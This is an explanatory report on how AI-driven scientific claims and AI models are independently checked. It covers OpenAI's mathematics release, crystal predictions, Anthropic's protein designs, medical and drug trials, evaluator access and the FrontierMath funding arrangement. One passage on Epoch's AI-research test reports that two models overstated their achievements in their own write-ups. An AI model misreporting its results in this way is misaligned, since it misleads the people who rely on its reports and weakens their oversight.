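OpenAI released its results on 6 October, a week after the group's advice appeared. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the advice informed the release.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and called such testing important |
| State how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 problems tried |
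| Provide machine-checked proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for about 42% of the results and promised more |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Estimated the computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro, about three on average |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub and said it was exploring alternatives |
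| Search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Fund human understanding, and let existing non-profits choose who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did best on the two items that matter most for checking whether the theorems are true and how often the model succeeds. It did worst on prompts, which outsiders need to judge how much the staff contributed. OpenAI must have the other 362 sets of prompts, and publishing them would have been far quicker than publishing a Lean proof. It may regard some of them as trade secrets, but its announcement doesn't give a reason for withholding them.

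Some of the group's requests are also hard to meet together. It wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible, which leaves little time for careful citations and readable papers. GitHub at least keeps a public record of changes, so readers could see which manuscripts OpenAI had repaired or withdrawn.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's "central premise", called the release a demonstration of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association is right that OpenAI rejected the first request in the group's advice. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention that the advisers it consulted had asked it not to do this kind of testing at all. But nearly all of the group's advice was for companies that would go on testing, and OpenAI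 followed a fair amount of it.

The group argues, with good reason, that outsiders can't rerun prompts on a model they can't use, so they have to take even a complete set of prompts partly on trust. OpenAI replies that it needs to test its internal models to develop better tools for science, and that it is working to release this one responsibly. As a compromise, a company could test its private models on problems like those in First Proof, where mathematicians already have the answers. That would measure a model's ability and leave the open problems until outsiders can use the model too.

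OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the results.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

AGMAI's advice covers only mathematics. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader, and scores what companies publish about their large general-purpose models. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover topics such as training data, compute, testing and use. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies.

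IBM came first with 95 out of 100, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, they share nothing about their training data or their models' risks.

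The average transparency score fell from 58 to about 40 in a year, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) called a significant decline. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the team changed some of the questions and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba.

The way the team collected the information may also have affected the scores. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, the seven companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Companies may have known of disclosures that the team couldn't find, or the more open companies may have been more willing to take part.

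Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies that sell only to businesses about five times as high as the rest on questions about how they built their models. Perhaps their customers ask for this information before they buy. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM probably has fewer secrets worth copying than the companies with the strongest models.

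Readers can't use the index to judge whether to believe a particular discovery. It covers a company's main model, not its research projects, and a company gets a point for publishing something whether or not anyone has checked it. The scores are a year old and cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. The team followed its own principles on financial ties by disclosing that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and that a colleague had reviewed his work.

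### Reasons for secrecy

Companies usually cite trade secrets, misuse or privacy when they withhold information. These reasons apply mainly to model weights, training data and code, which are near the bottom of the first table because outsiders can check them well. They hardly apply to the items at the top. Disclosing how much a company's staff helped, or what literature it searched, reveals very little that would help a competitor, enable misuse or identify patients.

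AI companies have real trade secrets to protect. A rival that got a model's weights would have the product, and a good prompt may contain know-how that took months to develop. In 2024 DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said that the limits on AlphaFold 3 balanced scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial drug work.

Vetted reviewers could check a lot without publishing any secrets. For example, they could visit OpenAI, pick 20 of its 372 October results at random, and rerun the original prompts on the model. If a fifth of the results had needed undisclosed human help, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1%. At Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, the computing for one round would cost $2,000 to $20,000. A model can fail on a problem it solved before, so the reviewers would have to repeat any failed runs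 several times before drawing conclusions.

OpenAI already allows similar access for safety assessments. Its report *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that in November the company began letting four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. It could presumably give a few mathematicians the same access.

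The risk of misuse can justify withholding a whole model. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release Astra 6.1 because it didn't meet safety standards in internal tests. A company that withholds a model can still let vetted scientists use it under supervision, or run other people's test questions on it and return the answers.

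The terms of access sometimes suggest which reason for restricting a model mattered most. DeepMind had consulted specialists about biological dangers before it announced AlphaFold 3. If those dangers had been the main reason it later restricted access, it would probably have judged applicants by how safely they would use the model. Instead, the terms excluded all commercial users, however careful, which fits Kohli's commercial explanation better. Withholding the model also did less to prevent misuse once others had released similar ones.

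Privacy is the easiest of the three to address, because researchers can often analyse records without getting a copy of them. OpenSAFELY, a system in England, runs researchers' code on patients' medical records and gives them only summary results. An AI company could do the same with its training data. If Mario Rodríguez Mestre agreed, a reviewer could search Claude's training data for distinctive phrases from his unpublished notes on the viral enzymes and report only whether any appeared. A match would settle much of that dispute. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, since someone might have reworded the notes.

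Vetted access is still a poor substitute for publication when publication is possible. The company usually has a say in choosing the reviewers, and everyone else has to trust their report. A small panel will also miss things that a larger group would catch. The people who found the fault in Sakana's kernels were not appointed reviewers, and a panel of three might never have timed the kernel that revealed it.

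## Repeating laboratory and clinical results outside the company

A company could publish every prompt, data file and line of code behind a result and still be wrong about what happens in a test tube. Correct code shows what a model predicts, but someone has to run an experiment or a clinical trial to find out whether a crystal forms, a protein binds to its target or a patient gets better.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026), a review of laboratories that AI systems help to run, distinguishes between the conditions a system orders, those that actually occur and those its instruments record. For example, a robot could set a furnace to 900°C and the sensor could read 900°C, so that the robot's records show no problem, even though the powder in one corner reached only 850°C and turned into a different compound.

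A claim about the physical world usually has to pass through four stages: someone predicts a result, a laboratory measures it, another laboratory reproduces it, and people use it. The other laboratory matters because a group that repeats its own experiment may repeat an error caused by a faulty sensor or an impure chemical. Xu and colleagues recommend counting attempted experiments, valid measurements and confirmed claims separately, since a robot can run a thousand experiments without confirming any claim.

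### Google DeepMind's predicted crystals

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its AI model GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

GNoME estimates the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms. The DeepMind team generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to pick the promising ones. The team then checked those with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum physics, and trained GNoME on the results. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that DFT eventually confirmed more than 80% of GNoME's picks when GNoME had a full structure to work from, up from under 6%. Both steps are calculations,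 so the 80% shows how well a fast calculation matches a slow one, not how many of the crystals anyone can make.

In these calculations, a crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds on a list. Adding compounds to the list can therefore reduce the number of crystals that count as stable. All 2.2 million crystals counted as stable when compared with the compounds in an existing database, but only 381,000 still did once the team also compared them with one another.

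The best physical evidence for GNoME's predictions came from chemists who had never seen them. Since March 2021, the date of GNoME's starting data, people elsewhere had made 736 of the crystals it predicted. Merchant and Cubuk wrote that this showed the predictions "accurately reflect reality". That is true of those 736, but they are only 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted crystals, and nobody knows how many of the others chemists had tried and failed to make. At least one group has since used GNoME's energies to help make new chlorides, according to Aykol (2024), a member of the GNoME team.

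Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence of predictions that were at once credible, new and useful. Almost 42,000 of the entries, about 11%, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which are unsuitable for products like phone batteries.

They also found that many predicted crystals were unrealistically ordered. In one, terbium and samarium atoms each have their own positions. The two metals are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, which chemists call disorder, and the mixed version would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. DFT doesn't predict this mixing because it finds the lowest energy at absolute zero, while the heat of a furnace favours mixing.

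Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known structure. But ten is a small sample. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new structure types. If each belonged to only one of the 381,000 crystals, ten random picks would include none of them about 28% of the time. Some of those types may seem new because of the same unrealistic tidiness. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method was sound and expected the list to contain some truly new compounds, but they called it a list of proposals.

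### The A-Lab and its correction

On the same day, a Berkeley team with two co-authors from DeepMind reported that robots could make materials like these. Their A-Lab mixes powders, heats them and examines the product with X-rays. Software reads the X-ray pattern and, if the recipe failed, chooses another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

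Chemists use the row of peaks in an X-ray pattern to identify a crystal, but two different crystals can have nearly the same pattern. A chemist who thinks she has made a new compound therefore has to check whether known compounds would explain the peaks equally well.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, did that check and concluded that the A-Lab had made nothing new. They found fault with 35 of the 36 results the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, some for several reasons. In 24, there was no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known. In 18, the predicted pattern fitted the measured one very badly. In 8, the team had compared the sample with a structure other than the one it had predicted, and 3 compounds were already in the standard database.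 Five of the compounds claimed as new were related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman's group had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and didn't claim that its interpretations were final. It praised the robots but objected to the word "new" and to the software used to interpret the patterns.

In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* in *Nature*. It narrowed "novel" to mean new to their prediction platform, removed the compound that had leaked from the training data, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials". The researchers had also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. The recheck confirmed 36 successes and left 4 inconclusive.

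The 36 confirmed successes contradict Leeman's group less than they seem to. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, so a sample can be a success by that standard even if Leeman's group would classify it as a long-known compound. The correction supports the claim that the robots usually make roughly what they aim for, which is useful, but it doesn't show that any of the compounds was new.

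The article has been corrected, but the one-line summary above it still describes "41 novel compounds", and in August 2026 DeepMind's announcement still credited the A-Lab with "more than 41 new materials".

Microsoft made a similar mistake when it chose a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen to demonstrate MatterGen, its model for inventing materials. Chemists had made the compound in 1971, and Juelsholt (2026) points out in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that it was in MatterGen's training data.

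### Thirty-four predictions in a Florida laboratory

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three large public databases list as stable or nearly so, to find out how often such predictions come true. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays.

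| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted compound, or another orderly arrangement of the same atoms | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted compound | 10 |
| A different disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate compounds | 11 |
| Something the team couldn't identify | 4 |

For three of the ten disordered results, the X-rays couldn't rule out the predicted order. Three of the eight successes were in old papers that the team found only after a more thorough search. By a strict standard, which counts only ordered compounds that nobody had reported, the 34 attempts produced three new materials.

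The 9% success rate doesn't show how many of DeepMind's crystals are real, because the targets weren't a random sample of its list and a compound that doesn't form in an electric arc may form some other way. The rate also depends heavily on who picks the targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a family chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15.

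The Florida team also found a promising filter. Eleven of its targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the stability threshold in one of the databases and had atoms that a calculation predicted would stay in place. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 targets did. But the team seems to have chosen this exact combination of criteria after seeing the results, so someone should test it on new compounds before relying on it.

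### Blind prediction contests

Outsiders tested the crystal claims only after the companies had announced them. In a blind prediction contest, the company doesn't choose the test, and the test comes before any announcement.

The best-known example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, hold back their results and give the organisers only the protein's sequence, the order of its building blocks. Teams have a few weeks to predict the shape. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

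DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2020. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

The contest's design ruled out most ways to inflate a score, so even people who distrusted DeepMind had little reason to doubt the result. DeepMind couldn't pick easy proteins, and AlphaFold couldn't have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them. About a hundred other teams tried the same proteins and had every reason to do well, so AlphaFold wasn't being compared with a weak baseline. Each team could submit five predictions per protein, but it had to say in advance which one it considered best.

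A contest result applies only to the task tested. CASP showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, which is still some way from finding a drug. A company can also enter only the contests it expects to win. Contests like this are rare because organisers need a steady supply of answers that exist but aren't public. One would still be possible for crystals if companies submitted predictions for a list of untried compounds, and several laboratories then tried to make all of them and published the failures too.

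### Anthropic's protein designs

Anthropic had outside laboratories measure its results, though it had no blind contest to enter in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed the binders, which are small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

Anthropic chose 16 targets, most of them common in tests of protein design. It gave Claude internet access, a large amount of computing and a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella. Claude then ran publicly available design programs, decided which of their proposals to improve and picked 30 designs per target in each run. Anthropic's staff approved requests for access, kept the computers running and ordered the proteins. They gave no scientific advice once Claude had started, though the long prompt may have included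 a good deal of it.

| Set-up | Limit on time and graphics-chip use | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 chip-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 chip-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours, 2,500 chip-hours per target | 35.1% |

Altogether, 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound. Anthropic had expected Claude might do better by focusing on one target, and it did. But this set-up also allowed nearly three times as much chip time per target, so the focus may not explain the improvement.

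The table leaves out a fourth set-up, in which Opus 4.8 worked on a few targets one at a time. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for it, but if every run produced 30 designs per target, the published figures imply about 4 binders from roughly 90 designs. At least one of those targets was notoriously difficult, so this rate isn't comparable with the others. However, Anthropic's summary gives a range of 22% to 35% "depending on the setup", and the implied rate for this set-up is well below that.

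Anthropic dropped one of the 16 targets because the protein clumped and the measurements were inconclusive. Claude probably made about 120 designs for it. Counting all of them as failures would bring the total to 1,440 designs and lower the overall success rate to 24.6%, so the omission has little effect on the rate.

The claim that Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets is less impressive than the hit rate. It combines results from both models and all the set-ups, and a target counts as a success if it has just one binder. Mythos Preview alone succeeded against at most 13. Even if only 5% of designs worked, a target with 90 designs would have a 99% chance of yielding at least one binder. A drug designer may need only one, but the hit rate is a better measure of skill.

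#### What the outside laboratories measured

Adaptyv, which made and tested the proteins with Twist Bioscience, describes its part in its own post. It measured how tightly each protein stuck to its target by testing five concentrations of the target, twice each. It received the designs under anonymous labels, so its staff couldn't favour one Claude model over the other.

Those labels didn't hide that the designs came from Claude. A stronger test would have mixed in human designs and some proteins known not to bind, all under code numbers. Two measurements in one laboratory share the same equipment and the same batch of protein, so they don't count as replication. Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether Adaptyv and Twist tested the same designs. It plans further tests to confirm the figures, and The Next Web noted that the study hadn't been through outside peer review.

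Anthropic says it has released its prompts, the designs and all the experimental data, so other laboratories can now repeat the work. Adaptyv also promised to put the sequences and measurements on its public database, but its post still had "coming soon" in place of the link. Anyone who has a sequence can order the protein and measure it without access to Claude.

#### The comparison with people

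Adaptyv runs public competitions to design binders, and Anthropic used several of the same targets. When Mythos Preview worked only on the protein RBX1, 40% of its designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. Claude's best design bound more tightly than the winning entry in five of six competitions, and less tightly in the one that targeted a protein from the Nipah virus.

Comparing the best designs is more convincing than comparing hit rates. An open competition probably attracts people of mixed skill, who bring the average down, but Claude's best design had to beat the best design any of them entered. The competitors also had more chances, since they entered 245 designs for RBX1 and Claude seems to have made about 90.

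Claude also had advantages, such as being able to read about earlier competitions online, whereas the entrants had to design their proteins before anyone knew the results. Anthropic partly dealt with this by including targets from Adaptyv's most recent competitions. For one of these targets, 15-PGDH, Claude's best design bound about 50 times as tightly as the best competition entry, which makes it unlikely that Claude was only copying old successes.

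Claude's share of the credit is harder to judge because public programs did much of the design work. Anthropic compares its hit rates with 10–15% for typical campaigns, a figure from Adaptyv's database, which covers other targets and probably older programs. In Anthropic's own results, every program that contributed at least 100 designs had a hit rate above 20%, so the programs may simply have become good. Anthropic could test this by running the same programs from a fixed script, with the same targets and chip time but without Claude. It could also give expert designers the same resources. Either comparison would help a drug company decide whether to pay for Claude or just download the programs.

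#### What nobody has tested

Binding is an early step towards a drug. Adaptyv says the next steps are to test whether the protein stays stable and can be manufactured, whether it does anything useful in living cells, and whether it is safe and effective in animals and people. Anthropic adds that small binders aren't a standard kind of drug. The data support the claim that Claude can produce proteins that stick to these targets, which is a real achievement, but they include no evidence yet about whether those proteins can treat a disease.

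Adaptyv also has an interest in the result. It sells this kind of testing and can sell more of it as AI designs more proteins. Its post invites readers to send in their own designs and connect AI agents to its laboratory. This interest shows in the post's enthusiastic claim that anyone curious can now run such a campaign for "a couple thousand $", when 2,500 chip-hours at $2 each would already cost $5,000. This interest probably affects the measurements much less, since customers pay Adaptyv for accurate data and it reported Claude's failures, including that none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein worked.

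The same announcement contains a much weaker result, from a single chemical sample. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw data on the sample, and Claude calculated its purity at 96.4%, very close to the laboratory's 96.33%. Anthropic also contrasts Claude's 25 minutes with the four days the laboratory took to deliver its report. Most of those four days were presumably spent waiting, since the laboratory recorded about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two analyses.

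### Microsoft's simulated patients

Researchers can't test a diagnosis on patients as freely as chemists can test a recipe in the lab, so they often start with simulated cases. Microsoft published one such study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors worked through cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

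| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors could use reference materials, which is an improvement on Microsoft's earlier study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). In that study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues didn't let doctors look anything up, and the doctors got only 20% right. Because the increase is between two different studies, reference materials may not account for all of it.

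Simulated cases let researchers give every participant the same patient, compare each answer with a known correct one, and repeat the test cheaply without endangering anyone. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO reasons well from written information and is good at choosing what to ask for next.

A simulated patient answers clearly and never forgets a symptom. In the 2025 version, another AI model held the case file and revealed facts on request. If someone ordered a test the real patient never had, the model made up a plausible result. The doctors also couldn't examine anyone or ask a colleague.

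The medical journal also chooses its cases because they are puzzling and have a definite answer, while most people who see a doctor have something ordinary. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with a certain complaint have a rare disease. A system that recognises 83% of them finds about 8. If it also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the other patients, about 50 people have tests they don't need. The 5% is invented, because nobody can measure the true figure from cases in which every patient has an unusual disease.

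The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and there MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still large. The next step would be to randomly assign real patients to doctors with or without the system, then count correct diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths. Such a trial would also test MAI-DxO alongside a doctor, which is how hospitals would probably use it.

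### The rentosertib trial

Drug companies already have to run trials of that kind. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large, late stage of testing that regulators usually require before approving a drug. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

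The earlier evidence is encouraging but limited. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave rentosertib or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks, mainly to test the drug's safety. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the margins of error were wide, and they overlapped.

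A registered Phase 3 trial is a much better test because the company has to state early, in a public registry, which outcome it will measure and how many patients it will recruit. If it later reports a different outcome, anyone can compare the two. These trials are also normally randomised and blinded, and they are far too slow and expensive for a company to run 20 and announce only the best one. Anthropic could have taken a similar step with little effort by posting its 16 targets, and its rule for what counts as a binder, before it ordered the proteins.

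A company can still influence a registered trial's results and how they are reported. Insilico chooses the dose, the kind of patient and the comparison treatment. Even after registration became law, some failed antidepressant trials went unpublished or were reported as successes.

Rentosertib's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. If the trial succeeds, it will show that rentosertib works, but not that AI finds drugs better than chemists do. Showing that would require counting all the drugs that companies have found with AI, including the failures. BenevolentAI, for example, announced in 2023 that its eczema drug had done no better than a placebo.

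## Who tests the models independently, and on what terms

In an independent evaluation, a body that the developer doesn't control designs the test, runs it and publishes the results. A tester that is a separate organisation may still take the developer's money, work on the developer's computers or need its permission to publish. Journalists often call a tester independent just because it is separate.

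### What to ask about a tester

A tester who earns fees from a developer may lose them after a harsh report, so readers should find out who pays for the testing. Readers should also ask who wrote the test, because a developer knows what its model does well and may steer the tester towards those tasks.

The version tested may also differ from the one people can use, as with Meta's Maverick on Chatbot Arena. Testers who work before a release have a similar problem, because the final model may not exist yet. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final model and which companies can supply sooner. The institute said it was an open scientific question how close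 that resemblance must be.

Testers also find it hard to keep their questions secret. Most leading models run on servers the developer controls, so the developer could keep a copy of every question a tester asks. UK AISI suggested that companies guarantee not to log test questions. *Position* (2025) argues that current methods protect testers' privacy poorly, and looks at solutions based on cryptography and special hardware. For example, a sealed computer could run the model on the questions and release only the score, so neither side would see the other's secrets.

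If the developer can stop a tester from publishing unfavorable results, readers will mostly see favorable ones, as happened with antidepressant trials.

The table compares four well-known testers. Artificial Analysis is a company that publishes rankings of AI models and sells data and private tests.

| | Epoch AI | METR | UK AISI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly charitable grants; OpenAI paid for one benchmark, FrontierMath | Individuals, charities and government bodies | The British government | Customers, including AI companies |
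| Who writes the test | Epoch, with mathematicians it recruits | METR | The institute | Partly the company itself, partly the makers of public benchmarks |
| Which version, and for how long | Mostly models on public sale | At Anthropic, internal systems, for as long as Anthropic allows | Often unreleased models or proxies, for a limited time | Mostly models on public sale |
| Who sees the questions | OpenAI sees most of FrontierMath | METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's laptops | The institute, if companies agree not to log them | Anyone, where the benchmark is public |
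| Who controls publication | Epoch for scores, OpenAI for FrontierMath's questions | METR, though Anthropic can require some deletions | The institute reports to the company before the model's release | Artificial Analysis, for its public rankings |

None of the four does best in every row. Artificial Analysis can buy access to a model on sale, but it has a conflict of interest because AI companies are among its customers. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see inside the company. METR's funders include government bodies such as UK AISI, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), so when METR and UK AISI agree, their judgments may not be entirely independent.

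METR's terms at Anthropic are unusually detailed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that the team would publish its results. Six people have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work.

Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can make METR remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model design. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Other companies should allow this too, because readers who can't see the missing text can still find out whether an outsider who saw it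 objected to its removal.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't say so because its contract barred it from naming OpenAI without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the launch but got it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its model o3 on 20 December. OpenAI used FrontierMath to promote o3, reporting a score of about 25% when earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*.

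Epoch AI hadn't explained what OpenAI got for funding the FrontierMath benchmark when a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the arrangement. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and answers to all of them except a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test, an advantage its competitors didn't have.

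Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about any of this. They could learn of it from Epoch's public disclosure in December or the argument that followed, but by then their problems were already in the benchmark. Epoch admitted that its contract hadn't prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the group "should have pushed harder" to be open from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

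OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI researcher also said the company hadn't used them to guide o3's development. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. A company can benefit from an answer key without training on it, by scoring many versions of a model in private and keeping the best.

The main safeguard was a set of 50 problems with secret answers. In *bruce's shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce pointed out that people at Epoch were citing this set as a safeguard before it existed. Epoch clarified that it was still "finalizing" the set.

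Even when finished, the secret set of 50 problems can expose only a large advantage. Suppose a model scores 25% on the problems OpenAI can see. If that is its true ability, it has a less than 1% chance of solving 5 or fewer of the secret problems, so such a score would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But it has about a 16% chance of solving 9 or fewer. A model whose true ability was 18% could therefore quite easily get a score consistent with 25%.

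Epoch tested o3 itself after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and got about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and the released o3 wasn't quite the model from December. But a customer who bought o3 because of the 25% score would still have been misled about what she was getting.

OpenAI also commissioned harder problems from Epoch. When Tier 4, the hardest level, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated benchmark can't distinguish between strong models because they all get nearly everything right.

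OpenAI's special access is a poor explanation for how good its models have become at mathematics. Within weeks of that score, the company published machine-checked results on open problems, which no answer key could have contained. The FrontierMath arrangement was flawed because people trying to judge o3 in December 2024 had no such proofs to examine and didn't know that OpenAI had the answers.

### Epoch's test of AI research

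In October 2026 Epoch AI tried a kind of test that doesn't need a secret answer key. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it took a recent AI training method invented by people and asked two models that hadn't seen the method to invent one as good. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement over the standard method each model achieved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 15% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. If the standard method had scored 60 and the human method 70, the models' methods would have scored 61.5 and 60.2.

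Both models overstated their achievements in their write-ups. Models have no financial or career stake in the results, so a research report can be too favourable even when its writer has nothing to gain. Companies increasingly use models to draft their reports, and somebody needs to check each draft against the experimental records before the company publishes it. In this case Epoch, which had no product to promote, did so.

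Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their training data already included the human method, so it's unclear how much they came up with and how much they reproduced from training. This kind of test works only on models whose training data doesn't include the method, so Epoch will have to keep finding new tests. The result also covers a single research task and two models that their makers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about how well today's best models do research.

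### The auditors that six companies have promised to hire

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made safety promises at the White House that include internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the agreement names no auditors and has no legal force.

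In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review whether the company has kept its promises.

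Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. There is no deadline for a public report either. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a narrow review that nobody outside the company will read.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the companies and the White House never defined who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that an auditor might review controls it helped design, and that customers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the audit didn't cover major risks. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods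 and submit their work to outside review.

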